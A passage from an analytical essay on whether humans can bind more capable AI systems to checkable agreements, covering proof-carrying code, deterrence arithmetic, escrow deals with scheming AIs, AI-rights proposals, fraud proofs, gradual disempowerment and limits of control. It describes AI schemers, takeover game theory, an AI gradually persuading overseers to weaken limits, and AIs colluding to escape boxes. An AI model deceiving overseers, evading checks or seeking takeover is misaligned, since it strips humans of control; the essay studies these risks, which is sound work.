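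They also discuss fining a seller if anyone finds a dense subgraph in its portfolio. But a seller building a portfolio under such constraints could create a dense subgraph without knowing it, and a buyer who found it could collect the fine even though the seller was honest. Another option is to change the payout formula so that a trap would need many more bad loans, perhaps enough for known algorithms to find it.

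### Making the proposer supply the proof

A city can refuse to run any program that arrives without a proof of the property the city cares about. The author then has to prove that the program is safe, so the city no longer has to search it for traps.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed a method for this in the 1990s, called proof-carrying code. A signature on a program shows only who made it, and even a trusted supplier can make mistakes or act maliciously. With proof-carrying code, the user doesn't have to trust the supplier at all. Necula and Lee (2007), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, outline the procedure. For the city it would work like this:

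1. The city publishes a safety policy, for example that valves A and B must never be open at the same time.
2. The AI system writes a program and a formal proof that it follows the policy, and delivers both together.
3. The city runs its own tool, a verification-condition generator, on the program. The tool works out a list of statements that must all be true for the program to be safe.
4. The city's proof checker confirms that the proof establishes every statement on the list.
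5. The city runs the program at full speed, with no further checks for this property.

Suppose the program starts with both valves closed and then handles messages one at a time. It opens A only if B is closed, and B only if A is closed. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true each time the program is ready for a new message. Here the invariant is "at most one valve is open". The generator's list includes these statements:

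- If both valves are closed, at most one is open.
- If at most one valve is open and B is closed, at most one is open after A opens.
- If at most one valve is open and A is closed, at most one is open after B opens.

All three are easy to prove, and closing a valve can't break the rule. Together they cover every possible sequence of messages, however long.

Now suppose the system multiplies two large primes to get a 600-digit number, then adds a line that opens A without checking B whenever a message is a factor of that number other than 1 or the number itself. Testers would almost certainly never send such a message. But the generator turns the new line into another statement: if at most one valve is open when such a message arrives, at most one is open after A opens. This is false because B might already be open. If the checker is sound, no proof of the statement will pass, so the city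 rejects the program without knowing the factors or even noticing the line.

The city still has to trust its generator, its checker and its description of how the machine works. If the valves stick in reality but never in the description, the proof doesn't apply to the real machine.

### What this policy costs

The proof covers only the property in the policy. A program that never opens both valves could still waste water or send the city's data elsewhere. To set a trap, a system would look for harm that the policy doesn't mention. Some terms, such as "act in the city's interest", are also too imprecise for a proof to cover.

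The city would also have to refuse useful programs that came without proofs. Let *v* be the value of a sound proposal, *h* the harm from a trap and *t* the chance that a proposal contains one. Accepting an unproved proposal is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − *t*) × *v* > *t* × *h*.

If *t* is 1%, the city should accept unless the harm would be at least 99 times the value. The city could reasonably accept an unproved plan for repainting the pump houses and refuse an unproved program for the chlorine valves. But the other party chooses when to set a trap. It could send a hundred honest plans to gain the city's trust, then put a trap in the plan where it would do the most harm. The city should therefore decide which plans need proofs by how much harm a trap could do, even if the other party has a good record.

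Proofs may become easier for the supplying party to produce. An AI system that can help write a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis can probably prove many facts about valves. The city would then have to turn away fewer good programs.

Making proofs easier to produce would help less with the portfolio of loans. A buyer can state exactly what "no trap" means, but nobody knows a short proof that a portfolio has no trap, even when it has none. A buyer who insisted on such a proof would have to reject honest portfolios along with rigged ones. The buyer would do better to ask for a portfolio built by public draw, because anyone can check whether the seller followed the draw.

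### Does every surprising property have a short explanation?

Neural networks pose a harder version of this problem, because people train them instead of writing them line by line. A network might behave safely on every input even if nobody, including its developer, could explain why. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has proposed a computational no-coincidence conjecture that bears on whether such behaviour always has an explanation that people could check. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

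The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. In a circuit for 30-bit strings, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, each of these has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. If there were none, chance would be a very poor explanation, because the odds against a random circuit having none are more than 10⁴⁴⁴ to 1.

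According to the conjecture, every circuit with this property has a structure that explains it, and a fast checker could recognise that structure with a short hint. The checker must accept every circuit that has the property, given the right hint, and reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) studies the same question for neural networks.

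If something similar were true of trained networks, an honest developer whose network was surprisingly safe could hope to show people why. But the conjecture is only that a hint exists, and finding it may be infeasible. The checker may also accept a few circuits that lack the property, so its approval would be weaker than a proof. If the conjecture is false, some safe designs may have no short explanation, and a city that always required one would have to reject them.

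Even if the conjecture is true, it wouldn't help the honest seller of loans. Random pooling almost never produces a dense subgraph, so the absence of a trap is not a coincidence that hidden structure would have to explain.

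## What does catching a breach give the weaker party?

Suppose the city's meters show that the water system has been adding less chlorine than it promised. The city now has evidence that would convince any engineer, but the water is no safer. Whether the system keeps its promise next month depends on the consequences it faces for being caught, and better meters can't make those consequences more severe.

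### When does a breach pay?

If the system keeps what it gains, it loses on average by breaching when *d* × *L* > *g* (the chance of detection times the loss exceeds the gain). Suppose the water system frees 40 days of computing time for its own purposes by skimping on treatment, and the city withholds 100 days if it finds out. The system then loses on average once the city detects more than 40% of breaches. If the city can withhold only 20 days, the system ends up 20 days ahead even when the city detects every breach, and the city learns only how often it has been cheated.

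The city is in a better position if it can also take back the gain. A breach then pays only when it goes undetected, and the condition becomes

*d* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *g*.

For a gain of 40 days, the city has to detect more than the following share of breaches:

| Loss the city can impose | If the system keeps its gain | If the city takes the gain back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 40% | 29% |
| 50 days | 80% | 44% |
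| 20 days | No rate is enough | 67% |
| 1 day | No rate is enough | 98% |

The city can take back computing time by deducting it from the next delivery, but it can't do the same with a copy of the system that has already left the waterworks.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. An honest system that the city penalises with probability *f* loses *f* × *L* on average, so the condition for deterring a system that keeps its gain becomes (*d* − *f*) × *L* > *g*. With 90% detection and a loss of 100 days, the system still does better to keep its promise if the city wrongly accuses it 30% of the time, but does better to cheat if that rate is 60%.

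The most obvious threat, shutting the system down, is also a weak deterrent if the system expects to be shut down anyway. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, that under present law an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's should expect the owner to switch it off or retrain it whatever it does. If a system is already 95% sure of being replaced, making shutdown certain removes only its remaining 5% chance of avoiding that. Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans have to give AI systems something to lose before they can deter them by threatening to take it away.

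### What could the system lose?

The city could deposit a year's computing time with a trustee, who releases a share to the system each month unless the meters show a breach. This arrangement, called escrow, suits a weaker party because the city only has to keep the deposit out of the system's reach and never has to seize anything from a stronger party.

Holding payment in escrow also allows time for better evidence to emerge. In 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed paying AI systems this way in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. Most of the money would stay invested until society had stabilised after the arrival of advanced AI. Investigators with much better tools would then use stored records to judge whether the system had ever sabotaged its work. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* makes a similar proposal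 and expects such checks to be extremely cheap by then. A system that hides a breach from today's checkers would therefore have to hide it from far more capable ones too. But the AI has to be patient. If it values a payment next year at 80% of a payment today, it values one twenty years away at about 1%.

Humans also control resources they haven't promised to anyone, such as power stations and chip factories. Salib and Goldstein suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI system attacked, which would probably hurt the AI more than it hurt people. They add that even an off switch that works only some of the time makes an attack riskier. In either case, the AI has to believe that humans would carry out the threat. A city with no other way to treat its water can hardly cut off the system that treats it, so a spare treatment plant might give it more leverage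 than better meters would.

The largest loss might be future trade. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and an AI system each choose whether to attack the other. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would do better if neither did. A pact against attacking wouldn't prevent this, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

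But courts can enforce small contracts, such as a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein therefore add a series of trades that continues until someone attacks, with each side gaining 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it could have by attacking.

That calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say impatience would in general just mean that more trades were necessary, but it can also make any number of trades insufficient. If each trade is worth *δ* times as much to the system as the one before, an endless series is worth no more than 3 / (1 − *δ*). This exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the system would have to value a gain a year away at 80% or more of the same gain today. In this model a less patient system would attack unless the trades became larger or more frequent.

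Even with patient parties, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to be the only one that doesn't attack. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a party does better to trade if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that the other will trade too. The chance has to be at least one half if lasting trade is worth 6,000, and at least about 91% if it is worth 5,100.

Salib and Goldstein also cite some evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved one party far more capable than the other.

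Trade also requires that humans have something to sell. An AI system could be better than people at every task and still gain by hiring them. If it can do either 100 units of research or 10 pump repairs in an hour, it gives up 10 units of research for each repair. A person who can do 1 unit of research or 2 repairs in an hour gives up half a unit per repair. Both sides gain if the AI trades the person anything between half a unit and 10 units of research for each repair. Salib and Goldstein concede that this argument fails if the energy that keeps people alive is worth more to the AI than their work.

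Finally, other AI systems might want the agreement kept. According to the economist Avner Greif, Maghribi merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean refused to hire any agent who had cheated one of them, so an agent could lose all his business by cheating a single merchant. The city would have similar protection if the AI systems that sold software and chips to the water system refused to deal with anyone who broke an agreement.

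Other AI systems might just as easily help an AI cheat. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* that AI systems with different goals would find it as hard to trust one another as humans and AI systems do. With a decent amount of effort, humans might become the more attractive partner. Redwood Research adds that today's humans can negotiate openly with an existing system, whereas a future AI can't yet promise it anything. Humans lose this advantage if the AI systems share goals.

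### A weak computer that binds stronger ones

Some blockchains already use bonds and checking to control computers far faster than themselves. Ethereum is a public ledger kept by thousands of computers that all repeat the same calculations, which makes it slow and expensive. Services called optimistic rollups do most of the work elsewhere, as follows:

1. An operator processes thousands of transactions on its own machines. It posts the result to the ledger together with a bond, a sum of money that the ledger holds.
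2. A challenge period begins, typically lasting about a week. Nobody can yet withdraw money from the rollup on the strength of the new result.
3. Anyone who has repeated the calculation and found a different answer can post a bond and challenge the result.
4. The two sides narrow their dispute to one step, as the debaters did with the prime numbers, and the ledger carries out that step itself.
5. The loser forfeits its bond, the winner usually gets part of it, and the ledger discards the result if it was false.

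This procedure is called an interactive fraud proof. One honest challenger can defeat any number of dishonest operators, but a false result stands if nobody challenges it.

The challenge period lets the ledger cancel a theft before paying out, so the bond can be much smaller than the sum at risk. If an operator tries to steal $100 million and has a 99% chance of being challenged, a bond of just over $1 million makes the attempt unprofitable. If the thief could take the money at once and keep it even after a successful challenge, the bond would have to be more than $101 million.

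Challengers need a reason to keep checking. If operators never cheat, nobody wins a forfeited bond, and challengers who check only for the money will stop. Cheating then becomes profitable again. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. Rollups rely partly on companies and users who check because their own money is at risk.

The ledger already holds a cheating operator's bond, so it doesn't have to overpower the operator. The ledger's own rules hold because the people who run its computers have their own deposits to lose, and because users agree on which version of the ledger counts. In 2016 someone exploited a bug in an investment fund called The DAO to take about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency, and most users moved to a version of the ledger that undid the theft. The bond also works because operators want money, which is valuable to them only while other people will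 accept it.

With a superintelligent partner, all of this could be missing. It might not want anything that humans can lock away. A rollup's challenger can repeat the operator's work on an ordinary computer, but a challenger to a superintelligence might have to be nearly as capable as the system it checks. The superintelligence might also find a way to break the ledger's digital signatures or exploit bugs in its software. The delay helps only when the other side's work can wait. The city could hold a new pump schedule for a week, but people drink treated water within hours.

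### Which deals have people proposed?

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. They would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because each of these could quickly shift the balance of power. A right not to be shut down wouldn't help much on its own. It would burden humans without bringing them a matching benefit, so an AI system would expect them to withdraw it.

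One objection to giving AI systems rights is that a system could save its earnings and use them to take over. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make no difference to a system too weak to threaten anyone, or to one so strong that it has nothing to fear or gain from humans. For systems in between, they expect conflict if there are no rights, so they argue that granting rights can at worst delay it. They admit that humans could be in a worse position by then. To reduce that risk, they would attach duties to the rights, such as keeping logs of computer use and not buying weapons. They would base penalties on how far a breach had helped the AI towards power humans couldn't control, since the breach might cause no immediate harm. This argument depends heavily on their assumption that both sides would otherwise attack. If careful supervision could keep such a system peaceful without rights,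 giving it property would add a danger.

Redwood Research proposes making deals with AI systems early, which keeps *g* small. A schemer is an AI system that pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own goals. An early schemer might have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it would expect a more capable successor with different goals to replace it soon. If it valued full control at 1,000, a 1% chance would be worth 10. A payment worth 20 that it thought had a 60% chance of arriving would be worth 12, so it would do better to accept. If its chance of success rose to 30%, the attempt would be worth 300, far more than the same offer. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Linkpost*, wrote that AI systems powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept such a deal.

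The most valuable thing to buy from an early scheming AI may be proof that it is scheming. Finnveden gives the example of an innocent-looking prompt that reliably makes other copies of the same model behave terribly. People might never find that prompt on their own, but they could test it in minutes. The prompt is therefore a certificate, and humans could pay for it on delivery without having to trust the AI that sold it.

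Most other promises are harder to check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which builds on these two proposals, groups the things humans might buy according to when humans could verify them. Humans can often check evidence of misalignment immediately, but they can probably confirm only in hindsight that a system refrained from attempting a takeover. The essay therefore recommends considering deals that both sides can complete soon.

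It also argues that a worthwhile deal may not always exist. If AI progress is very fast, there may be only a short period between the last systems that humans can control without paying them and the first that no affordable payment would satisfy. The human negotiators may also lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. For example, no company can promise a share of the distant future on behalf of everyone who will live in it.

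### How can the AI trust the humans?

A promised payment deters an AI system from breaching an agreement only if the system believes it will be paid. Redwood Research considers this the main obstacle to deals, and Finnveden shows how much distrust can reduce an offer's value. Suppose humans sincerely offer an AI system half of all future resources. There may be only a 50% chance that they keep their word, and the system may halve the offer's value again because it can't be sure that what it sees is real. The offer is then worth 12.5% of future resources to the system. That might be enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but Finnveden hesitates to recommend giving up so much.

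Here the AI system is the verifier, and greater intelligence doesn't make up for having no independent source of facts. Its developer can show it forged emails, or erase its memory of a negotiation and negotiate again using what it revealed the first time. Guan and colleagues use the same power when they rewind a model to catch it lying. So as humans become able to check an AI system more completely by resetting it, the system has less reason to believe their promises.

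Several measures could help:

- Humans could pay a foundation whose trustees have a legal duty to further the AI system's interests, so that the system would have to trust the trustees more than the laboratory. Redwood Research admits that this duty might be hard to make legally binding.
- A laboratory could promise never to lie to a model in messages that carry a marker only the laboratory can produce.
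- Humans could make small deals and pay at once, which would build up a record that later systems might know about from their training data.
- The city could write part of its promise as a program, for example one that releases computing time whenever the agreed readings arrive. The water system could read the program and prove what it does, but it would still need evidence that the city was really running it.

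Finnveden also advises against trying to deter, punish or threaten AI systems, and wants deals that leave both sides better off. The deterrence condition treats a fine and a forfeited reward of the same size as equal losses, but they are very different to the AI system. Forfeiting a payment from escrow leaves it no worse off than if there had been no deal, whereas a threat can leave it worse off and gives it a reason to disarm whoever made the threat. Finnveden also suggests that companies promise to repay any AI system that helps them without a prior agreement, generously enough that it won't regret helping.

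### Must the two sides be roughly equal?

Thomas Hobbes considered the same problem in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others, so everyone has a reason to want peace. But agreements still need someone to enforce them, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes thought that a man with irresistible power would have no reason not to rule the others as he pleased.

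In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He wrote that humans ought to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could have no property rights against us. Humans might be in the same position with a superintelligence. They could then hope for kindness, but an agreement would add nothing to that hope.

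Hume's condition requires less than equality between the parties. Salib and Goldstein give an example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 40% of the total to each side, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI system instead has a 95% chance of winning, fighting is worth 76% to the system and 4% to the humans, which still leaves 20% to bargain over. The humans would get a poor deal, but the system would have a reason to keep it. That reason disappears only if the system can win with certainty and without damage, and Salib and Goldstein think a system would have to be extremely powerful to do that. They also compare the weaker party to the small fish that safely clean the teeth of predators.

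The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the paper on traps hidden in derivatives, is more hopeful. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues that detection matters more than prevention. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to escape detection with every request. If each request had an independent 5% chance of being detected, the chance of making a hundred undetected would be about 0.6%. A very capable system might have a much better chance of escaping detection if it found a single blind spot and used it every time.

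Barak repeats a remark by his former colleague Butler Lampson that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock. The alarm deters them because somebody may come when it rings. Barak's main examples are people who misuse AI, and police can arrest them. If a superintelligence broke an agreement, the city would need someone other than the police to respond.

Barak expects other AI systems to defend humanity against a hostile one. He argues that the harm a hostile party can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He thinks humanity could likewise survive an unaligned superintelligence if more computing power went into defence than into attack. He doesn't think humans could manage this alone, and writes that "we'd be doomed"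 if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

This is close to Hobbes's second route for the weak, joining with others. An agreement could then bind a superintelligence even if only humans' allies had power over it. But the allies would hold the leverage, so the city would have to check the conduct of the AI systems defending it to make sure they were really on its side. Those systems would also be far more capable than the people checking them.

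## Would the arrangement last if the gap in ability never closed?

Suppose the city has found terms it can check and a penalty that works. The last of the five premises is that the terms stay checkable and the penalty keeps working for as long as AI systems remain more capable than people. Over decades, rare errors in checking could add up. The city could also lose its power to impose the penalty, even if it noticed every breach.

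### How errors add up

Suppose each check accepts a false claim with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰. If a prover submitted 10¹⁵ false claims, its chance of getting even one accepted would be at most

10¹⁵ × 2⁻⁸⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is less than one in a billion. With statistical soundness, this bound holds however capable the prover is. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, notes that at error rates as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a hardware fault is far more likely than an unlucky draw. A city that relied on such checks would do well to run each one on several machines.

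With any fixed error rate, an error becomes almost certain over enough checks, so the error rate must keep falling if the arrangement is to last for ever. Suppose the number of checks doubles every year, and the verifier adds two coin tosses to each check every year. Each check's error then falls to a quarter annually, so the yearly risk halves. The total risk over all future years is at most twice the first year's, or less than two in a billion. In the graph protocol, a check that took 80 rounds at the start would take 280 after a century.

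Human judges can't reduce their errors this way. A judge who accepts 1% of false claims has a 63% chance of accepting at least one out of 100, and a 99% chance out of 459. If the judge also rejects 1% of true claims, and the agreement ends at the first rejection, an honest system has only an even chance of passing 69 checks. An agreement that relies on human judgement therefore has to survive some wrong verdicts, for example by allowing appeals.

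How much a 1% error rate matters depends on the breach. If the water system skimps on chlorine a hundred times and the city detects 99 of the breaches, the system has probably lost more than it gained. But if a single undetected breach would permanently free the system from the city's control, it might accept being caught 99 times first. The city would need to be able to stop it the first time it was caught.

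### More to check every year

The amount of AI work to check may also grow faster than the time people have to check it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

Suppose a panel of residents has time to read all one million replies that the water system sends this year. The number of replies doubles every year, but the panel's time stays the same. The system also proves that it ran a certain computation correctly. That computation takes 2⁴⁰ steps today, and the number of steps doubles every year. The work of checking the proof grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of steps.

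| Years from now | Share of replies the panel can read | 5% of the replies | Work to check the proof, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 50,000 | 1 |
| 1 | half | 100,000 | 1.05 times |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 51 million | 1.6 times |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 52 billion | 2.3 times |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 54 trillion | 3.1 times |

Reading everything soon becomes impractical, but checking the proof gets only slightly harder. Carlson also recommends proofs that are easy to check by sampling, which the PCP theorem makes possible. These methods reduce the work of checking the computation, but the verifier still has to read the input data. If the number of meters doubles every year, so does the number of measurements the city's computers have to read.

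Random sampling also needs very little human time. Even with a trillion replies, the panel's 90 random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing a system that misreported 5% of the verdicts, but that 5% would be 50 billion verdicts. To keep the number of misreported verdicts below 50,000 after ten years, the panel would have to detect a misreporting rate of about 0.005%, which would take roughly 94,000 judgements.

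Even affordable checking costs money, and the city's competitors may not pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight could lose business to those that oversee their AI systems less. The city's agreement could end because a neighbouring city had cheaper water, even if every check had worked.

### Losing leverage while every check passes

The economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could gradually remove this dependence without any system seizing power. Each system might meet its specification exactly while people lost their influence over society as a whole. In an agreement, *d*, the chance of detecting a breach, would then stay high while *L*, the loss that humans could impose, fell towards zero.

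People could come to depend on checking tools they can't inspect. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions in government may become too complex for people to review, and that any review may depend on more AI. Reading a tool's source code isn't enough to show that the tool is trustworthy. In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can insert a flaw into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in their source code.

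The city has a good defence because a proof checker doesn't have to improve when the prover does. The city could keep a short program that people have read line by line, and run it on several makes of computer built before AI systems designed chips. These old machines could keep up with proofs if the computation needed to check them grows as slowly as in the table. They would eventually fall behind on Lean proofs, which a checker has to read in full.

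The terms could also change. An agreement that lasts a century will need revising, and AI systems are already more persuasive than human experts in conversation. Suppose the water system gives the council a plausible reason each year to lower the minimum chlorine level by 2%, and the council agrees. After 35 years the minimum is about half what it was, and the system has never broken the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar change in national politics, where politicians still make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

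The city could make the terms very hard to change, but then new activities would fall outside them. If today's terms cover everything AI systems do, and their activity doubles every year through new activities, the same terms will cover about a thousandth of it in ten years. Banning every activity that isn't on a list would be another promise about everything AI systems do everywhere, which nobody can check. Limits on resources would stay useful for longer, because a cap on electricity or chips also applies to activities nobody has thought of yet, although a more efficient system could do more within the same cap.

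Finally, the means of enforcement could pass to the AI side. Governments have had to consider their citizens because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer needs its people to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens. The city could similarly lose the spare treatment plant that lets it do without the water system. The plant stands idle every year, so the council cuts its budget, and its engineers retire.

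Suppose the loss the city can impose starts at five times what the system gains from a breach, and shrinks by 10% a year. The penalty would stop deterring the system after sixteen years, whether the city detects 99% of breaches or all of them. The city would therefore do better to test its own leverage than to improve detection, for instance by running on the spare plant for a week each year. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for whole societies, such as the AI share of economic output and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems.

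### Would people let this happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but people have often organised against new technologies or changed how they were used. Fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrived.

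Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance difficult. Jedlička gives reason to doubt that people would give up their leverage without a fight, but he doesn't show that they would win. Automation could also weaken strikes, boycotts and votes, so people would have to react early. If the gap never closed, they would also have to succeed every time, because a single failure might lose them the spare plant for good.

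Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could instead make institutions far more stable than any in history. Computers could store an institution's values in detail, correct copying errors and keep copies in many places, so only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt the storage.

Keeping a few extra copies of an agreement can make losing its text much less likely. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in a year, independently of the others, and every year someone compares the copies and restores the majority version. With three copies, most of them would be damaged in the same year about three times in a million years. With nine, this would happen about once in eight trillion years.

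But a superintelligence's attempt to escape an agreement would be intelligent action, so the argument helps the weaker party only if systems powerful enough to defend the agreement aim to keep it in place. The same stability would preserve an agreement that had turned out badly for humans.

### AI systems that check their successors

Carlson tries to make the protection last. He worries that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could improve itself so fast that new generations would follow one another within days or hours. He proposes that humans use interactive proofs to verify that the first AGI is safe. That AGI, designed to want safe successors, would then verify the second generation in the same way, and so on.

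Carlson makes behaviour checkable by giving each permitted principle, and each rule for combining principles, its own prime number. If two principles have the numbers 2 and 3 and the rule combining them has the number 5, the resulting behaviour has the number 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The prover has to show how it derived a behaviour, and the verifier can check this by multiplying. No derivation can lead to 77, because its prime factors, 7 and 11, are not among the permitted primes.

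The arithmetic can't establish that the system's actual behaviour is the one that 30 represents. Carlson also concedes that nobody can yet state ethical principles precisely enough to number them, and that a behaviour without a derivation may be one that the principles don't cover. He calls his methods "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety.

If each generation's check had an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total risk over a trillion generations would be below 10⁻¹⁸. If each check were instead 99% reliable, a chain of 100 would hold only 37% of the time. The chain is therefore reliable only for claims exact enough for an interactive proof. People hardly need the chain for those claims, because statistical soundness lets them question the thousandth generation directly, as safely as the first. Intermediaries would be most useful for claims that people can't state or judge themselves,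 but each link is then only as reliable as its judge.

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, removes humans from the checking because he thinks they would be too slow, might not understand the arguments, and could be tricked. In his protocol, many superintelligences with very different designs are each isolated in a box. Each can modify itself with the others' approval, submit a proof that it is aligned, and vote on the others' proofs. The largest group whose votes consistently agree decides what counts as correct. Systems gain reputation by voting with this group, and they need both a high reputation and an accepted proof to leave their boxes.

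Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Honest students will all name the same tyre, but five liars who each pick one at random have a 1 in 256 chance of doing so.

The comparison works only if there are many possible lies and no obvious favourite. If each liar had a 60% chance of naming the front right tyre, all five would name it about 8% of the time. A vote on a proof has only two answers, and systems whose goal is to be released could each decide, without communicating, to accept every proof. They would then always agree, and might become the group whose votes define the correct answer.

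Negozio relies on the conjecture that agents converge on true opinions as they become more intelligent. Even if they do, the systems might not report what they believe. He also leaves open how to build sufficiently different superintelligences and how to keep them in their boxes. Humans who adopted this protocol couldn't check its verdict, so it wouldn't help them hold the released systems to an agreement.

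### Is lasting control impossible?

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't remain safely in control of a superintelligence. He illustrates different kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under delegated control, it ignores the passenger's wishes and stops at the gym because it has decided the passenger needs a workout. Between these extremes, the car may wait for a safe place to stop or guess that the passenger needs a toilet.

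He argues that explicit control can't be complete, because a system given the order "Disobey!" fails to follow an order whether it obeys or not. Under delegated control, the AI system decides everything. Anything in between trades some control for some safety, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from the 1950s, under which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it has to counter. People don't have enough responses to match everything a superintelligence might do.

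The paradox shows only that no system can obey every conceivable order, and an agreement can leave out contradictory orders. Ashby's law is a more serious problem for anyone who tries to block each harmful action in turn. An agreement is meant to give the other party a reason not to take those actions. The city can compare a chlorine reading with a limit without predicting how the water system thinks. But Ashby's law still applies to the meters, which the city has to protect against every method of tampering.

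Yampolskiy sets a standard of 100% certainty, which even a proof with a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of error doesn't meet. He accepts that people could trade some capability for some control and get a useful system with limited risk, but he thinks partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Carlson replies that Yampolskiy overlooks how small the chance of error in a probabilistic proof can be. That is a good answer for claims that people can state exactly, but most of what Yampolskiy fears can't be stated that way.

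Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, said a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every design that keeps its goals stable with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. An endless series of risks doesn't have to end in failure. If the first modification has a 0.1% chance of going wrong and the chance halves each time after that, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. If the chance stays at 0.1%, failure becomes more likely than not after 693 modifications. Yampolskiy hasn't ruled out that real systems could achieve the falling risk, though nobody has shown that they can.

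Christiano adds that our failure to solve the problem so far is only weak evidence that no solution exists. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argue that designers have an advantage over the systems they build because they choose the systems' goals. They concede that a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible to control if it is trying to escape. This advantage would help a laboratory more than it would help a city that has to bargain with an existing system.

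### How much larger must the stronger player be?

Game theorists have a precise result about when a more complex player can exploit a simpler one. In odds and evens, two players each show 0 or 1, and one wins if the numbers match while the other wins if they differ. Nobody can win more than half the time on average against an opponent who chooses 0 or 1 at random with equal probability.

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) studied endlessly repeated zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. Ben-Porath asked how many states a player needs to exploit an opponent with *n* states.

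The smaller player can defend itself by tossing a coin for each of its *n* states before the game starts, then playing the resulting sequence repeatedly. The larger player has to work out which sequence it faces. Three states allow only eight sequences, so a slightly larger automaton can watch three rounds and predict the rest, but 100 states allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Ben-Porath proved that if the larger player has, say, *n*² or *n*¹⁰ states, its advantage disappears as *n* grows. It needs exponentially many states to gain a lasting advantage.

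With enough states, the larger player can win almost every round. In the method Ben-Porath used, it lists every possible opponent, plays perfectly against the first, and moves to the next whenever it loses a round. For three-state opponents, the list has 17,496 entries. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, noticed that the list only needs to cover what an opponent does while losing every round, which leaves at most 68 possibilities. He proved that beating every *n*-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds requires about 2ⁿ states, and that 2ⁿ times some fixed power of *n* is enough.

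This gives the weaker player surprisingly good prospects even when the gap keeps widening. Suppose both players start with 100 states and the stronger one doubles every year. If the weaker player never grows, the stronger one passes the threshold of 2¹⁰⁰ states after 94 years. If the weaker player adds just one state a year, the threshold also doubles every year, and the stronger player never reaches it.

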